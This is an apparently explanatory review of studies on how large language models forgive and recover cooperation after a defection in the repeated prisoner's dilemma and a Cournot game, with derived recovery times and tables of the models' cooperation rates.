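After its one defection, the partner in this test cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 could earn the most points by defecting in every remaining round. Under the standard payoffs, defecting for nine rounds would earn 45 points, compared with 27 for forgiving. GPT-4 may therefore have been exploiting a harmless partner rather than refusing to forgive. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. The partner's defection also came in the first round, before the two had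 cooperated. A better test would use a partner that responds to the model's moves and defects only after cooperation is established.

### Five models, one situation at a time

Pal and colleagues asked models directly what they would do after each possible outcome of a round. In the prompt, they gave the standard payoffs, called cooperation L and defection R, and said the interaction would last several rounds. They then told the model what both players had done in the previous round and asked it to choose. They asked each model 50 times about the first round and 50 times about each of the four outcomes. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

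| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

Dividing each count by 50 gives a memory-one policy for each model. Claude's is (1, 0, 1, 1), the memory-one relative of Forgiver, and GPT-4o's is grim trigger. Gemini's is close to win-stay, lose-shift, except that it often keeps defecting after mutual defection. GPT-5's is between Claude's policy and win-stay, lose-shift. Llama's resembles generous tit-for-tat, and only Llama ever cooperated immediately after being exploited.

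Pal and colleagues ran ten-round games between the models, but they never forced a defection to see how play would continue. Only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round when the prompt said there would be exactly ten. The paper's probabilities are still enough to calculate how two copies of each model would recover from a defection.

When two copies of GPT-5 play each other and one is forced to defect, the other always defects in the next round. In that round, the offender cooperates with probability 0.54, which swaps their roles and repeats the situation. With probability 0.46 it defects again, and after this mutual defection both cooperate. On average, the pair therefore spends 1/0.46 ≈ 2.2 rounds with a lone defector, including the round of the forced defection, and one round in mutual defection, for a recovery time of about 3.2 rounds.

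The next table gives the same calculation for every model and for two reference policies. All its figures are derived rather than observed. The last two columns show what an exploiter would earn per round in a long game.

| Policy | Mean recovery time | Joint points lost | Constant defector earns | Alternator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | 1 a round | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 rounds | 26.5 | 2.18 | 1.55 |
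| GPT-4o | never | about 4 a round | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 rounds | 6.2 | 3.00 | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 rounds | 4.1 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 rounds | 3 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Always cooperate | 1 round | 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

Neither Claude nor GPT-4o returns to cooperation when playing a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round, while two copies of GPT-4o defect together and earn 1 point a round. Two copies of Gemini do return to cooperation, but they lose many points because they both defect for most of the rounds before that.

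No exploiter earns more than 3 points a round from any of the five models. This agrees with Pal and colleagues' finding that all five policies are equilibria in an endless game. But a constant defector earns exactly as much against Claude and GPT-5 as it would from mutual cooperation. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last, the defector's early gain puts it ahead, so neither policy is still an equilibrium.

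Recovery depends on the pair as well as on the model. If a Claude agent plays a GPT-5 agent, the same probabilities give a recovery time of 5.3 rounds when Claude defects by accident and 4.3 when GPT-5 does. GPT-5 sometimes defects again after exploiting its partner. This leads to mutual defection, after which both cooperate. Two copies of Claude never reach mutual defection, because the one that defected always cooperates straight away.

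Claude's policy also came first in 12 of 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated from the five models' policies. These tournaments had no errors, so they hardly tested recovery. In the tournament based on the policies above, both players cooperated throughout every match without Gemini, scoring 3 points a round. Gemini was the only model that sometimes opened with a defection. GPT-4o scored lowest against it, averaging 2.85 points a round, compared with Claude's 2.98.

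### How firm the derived figures are

The probabilities are uncertain because they are estimated from 50 queries per situation. For each model, the table varies the most important probability over the range that Pal and colleagues give.

| Model | Probability varied | Range | Mean recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Cooperating after exploiting the partner | 0.40 to 0.67 | 2.7 to 4.0 rounds |
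| Llama 3.3 70B | Cooperating after being exploited | 0.16 to 0.40 | 6.3 to 2.6 rounds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperating after mutual defection | 0.29 to 0.56 | 18 to 6 rounds |

GPT-5 and Llama could therefore rank in either order. Claude's "never" is also uncertain, because it is based on 0 cooperative answers out of 50. If Claude's true probability of cooperating were 7%, the top of its range, two copies of Claude would recover after about 14 rounds.

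The calculation also assumes that a model acts in a real game as it did in these isolated questions, and that it chooses at random in each round. Pal and colleagues used settings that make answers nearly deterministic, so a count such as 27 out of 50 may mean the model was close to indifferent between two answers, not that it had a policy of randomising.

The prompt showed only the last round, which ruled out any repair that depends on remembering who defected first. It also told the models to answer with a single letter and no explanation, but they may still have reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to high. The prompt presented every past move as a choice and did not mention mistakes, although mentioning them had changed GPT-4's behaviour.

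### When the game may end or cooperation costs more

Pal and colleagues then added a sentence giving the probability that the interaction would end after each round. Forgiveness is less safe in shorter games, so a model that responds to incentives should forgive less as this probability rises.

Claude gave the same answers at every stopping probability from 1% to 50%. Llama switched to grim trigger, or something very close to it, when the prompt mentioned any stopping probability, even 1%. It did not become stricter as the probability rose, because it already retaliated after every defection. GPT-5 adjusted gradually. The last two columns of the table again show derived values for two copies of GPT-5.

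| Chance that each round is the last | Cooperates after exploiting | Cooperates after mutual defection | Mean recovery time | Chance of recovering before the game ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 100% | 8.1 rounds | 92% |
| 10% | 84% | 98% | 7.5 rounds | 52% |
| 20% | 78% | 100% | 5.5 rounds | 37% |
| 50% | 18% | 64% | 5.0 rounds | 11% |

Two copies of GPT-5 recover more slowly when the offender is more willing to cooperate after exploiting its partner. The offender cooperates 86% of the time when the prompt gives a stopping probability of 1%, compared with 54% when it gives no probability, and recovery takes 8.1 rounds instead of 3.2. The injured copy always retaliates, so if the offender cooperates, the two swap roles. This cycle ends only when the offender defects again, in the same round as the retaliation. Ranking the two prompts by how often the offender cooperates would therefore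 put their recovery speeds in the wrong order.

Pal and colleagues report that in the work by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt gave any termination probability, however small. GPT-4o and the other newer models mostly continued to cooperate when given the same kind of information.

In other experiments, Pal and colleagues varied the cost of cooperating, using payoffs equivalent to a donation game with a benefit of 10 and a cost between 0 and 10. GPT-5 responded roughly as theory suggests, and its derived recovery time rose from 3.9 rounds at a cost of 1 to 8.4 rounds at a cost of 9.

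Claude kept the same policy at every cost from 0 to 9. Like Forgiver, this policy is safe from constant defectors only if the benefit is at least twice the cost, so in an endless game it was an equilibrium up to a cost of 5. Pal and colleagues also tested the policy against a million random memory-one opponents and measured what share earned more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. The share was 33% at a cost of 6 and 89% at a cost of 9.

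After being exploited, Llama cooperated in 5 of 50 answers (10%) when the cost of cooperating was 5, and in 22 of 50 (44%) when it was 8. At the higher cost, the limit on forgiveness for a reactive policy is only 20%, and the random opponents all scored higher against Llama than Llama did against a copy of itself.

### A defection injected into a running game

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, came closer to the full test by changing moves during play. Their Gemini Pro agents played a Cournot game, in which two firms choose how much to produce and each unit earns less as total output rises. The firms cooperate by producing little. Under the study's payoffs, each earns 28.1 points if both produce 3.75 units, and 25 if both produce 5, the single-round equilibrium.

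The two agents had settled on 3.75 units by round 5. In round 6, the experimenters set one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable response to 3.75. The other agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, the experimenters cut the offender's output to 2.5, and the other agent returned to 3.75.

Yao and colleagues call the cut an apology, but it also acts as compensation, because producing less than the cooperative amount lowers the offender's payoff and raises the other agent's. The test therefore shows that the agent returned to cooperation after a generous concession, but not what would have happened if the offender had only gone back to 3.75, or if the experimenters had stopped interfering after round 6.

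The instructions may also have encouraged this response. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print, written for their other game, instructs the agent to match a cooperative opponent and to punish an exploitative one in the next round. The test also leaves little time to see whether recovery lasts. In a separate run without an injected defection, an agent began raising its output in round 9 because the game was about to end, and played purely for its own profit in round 10.

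### Averages over many games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models saw the full history of each game and knew how many rounds it would last. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected.

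| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso describes most of the Claude models and GPT-4.1 as strict reciprocators, and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders because they almost never forgive. The groups overlap on this measure, since GPT-4.1 cooperated after defection less often than Gemini 3 Pro did. Affonso also argues that the Claude models, which cooperated after 4% to 9% of defections, forgive often enough to prevent permanent mutual defection after a single offence. But two generous tit-for-tat players who forgive 4.5% of defections take 22 rounds on average to recover,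 and most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds.

The rates aren't recovery probabilities, however, because they combine ten different games, including public goods games with several players, and many kinds of opponent. A constant defector defects far more often than a partner who slips once, so responses to constant defectors weigh heavily in the average. In a ten-round game against a constant defector, for example, a tit-for-two-tats player would cooperate after the first defection and defect after the next eight. Its rate would be 11%, even though it cooperates after every isolated slip.

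For the nine frontier models, Affonso ran only one trial for each combination of game and opponent, and all the opponents played fixed strategies. The models also knew when the game would end. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. A forced defection in round 9 would therefore make Gemini look unforgiving even if it would forgive in a longer game.

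Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had earlier run evolutionary tournaments in which two language-model agents competed with ten standard strategies, under several termination probabilities. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, Claude agents were forgiving reciprocators, Gemini agents exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, and OpenAI's agents were relatively cooperative. These descriptions also come from cooperation rates after each outcome, averaged over games in which the agents could see up to 20 rounds of history. Pal and colleagues point out that such averages describe the models' behaviour in those games but do not identify the policies behind it.

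Willis and colleagues, whose work Pal and colleagues also summarise, did add noise. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies in words, turned these into programs and let the programs compete. Noise led to more mutual defection and lower payoffs among Claude's strategies, although some prompts made them more robust.

### How much the prompt decides

Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's recovery more than switching to another model does. The table shows derived recovery times, in rounds, for two copies of each model playing each other under four versions of the prompt used by Pal and colleagues. Where two numbers appear, one is derived from the published counts and the other from the published probabilities, because the two are inconsistent.

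| Model | Last round shown | Last two rounds shown | 1% stopping probability stated | "Play like a pro" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | never | never | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | never | 7.7 or 9.4 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | never | never | 13.5 or 2.9 | 85 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 1.2 | never | never |

When "Play like a pro" is added to the prompt, Claude goes from not recovering cooperation to having the fastest recovery in its column, because it now defects again after exploiting its partner in 45 of 50 answers. The same sentence changes Llama from a generous player to a grim one.

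A second round of history gives the models enough information to repair cooperation better, but only Llama recovers faster with it. Llama's policy would rank first if judged only by recovery time, but it recovers quickly because it tolerates too much defection. With two rounds shown, Llama cooperates with a constant defector in two rounds out of three, so the defector earns 3.67 points a round, and an alternator earns 3.71. Pal and colleagues find that this policy is not an equilibrium.

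Claude does worse with the longer history. After a slip, two copies alternate between mutual defection and a lone defection, and average 1.75 points a round instead of 2.5. GPT-5's recoveries don't always last. When it had been the lone defector in the round before a return to mutual cooperation, it defected again immediately after the return in 4 of 50 answers.

Instructions about goals have an even larger effect. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude defected in every situation and GPT-4o and Gemini defected in most, although the original prompt had already defined the reward as total points. A forced defection would then have no cooperation to disrupt. With "Be a saint", every model except Llama cooperated in every situation, so any pair of these models would recover from a forced defection in one round, but any defector could exploit them.

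Two of the studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and got incompatible results. In Pal and colleagues' study, it cooperated in 26% of answers after being exploited, close to the 22% that Affonso found after an opponent's defection. But it always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' study, and in only 14% of cases after an opponent's cooperation in Affonso's. Affonso's study used more games, a longer history, a known ending and a setting that makes answers more random. Any of these could account for the difference, and neither study varied them one at a time.

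Newer versions of a model can also behave very differently from older ones. Affonso found that cooperation rates fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Recovery times derived for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 are therefore weak evidence about their successors.
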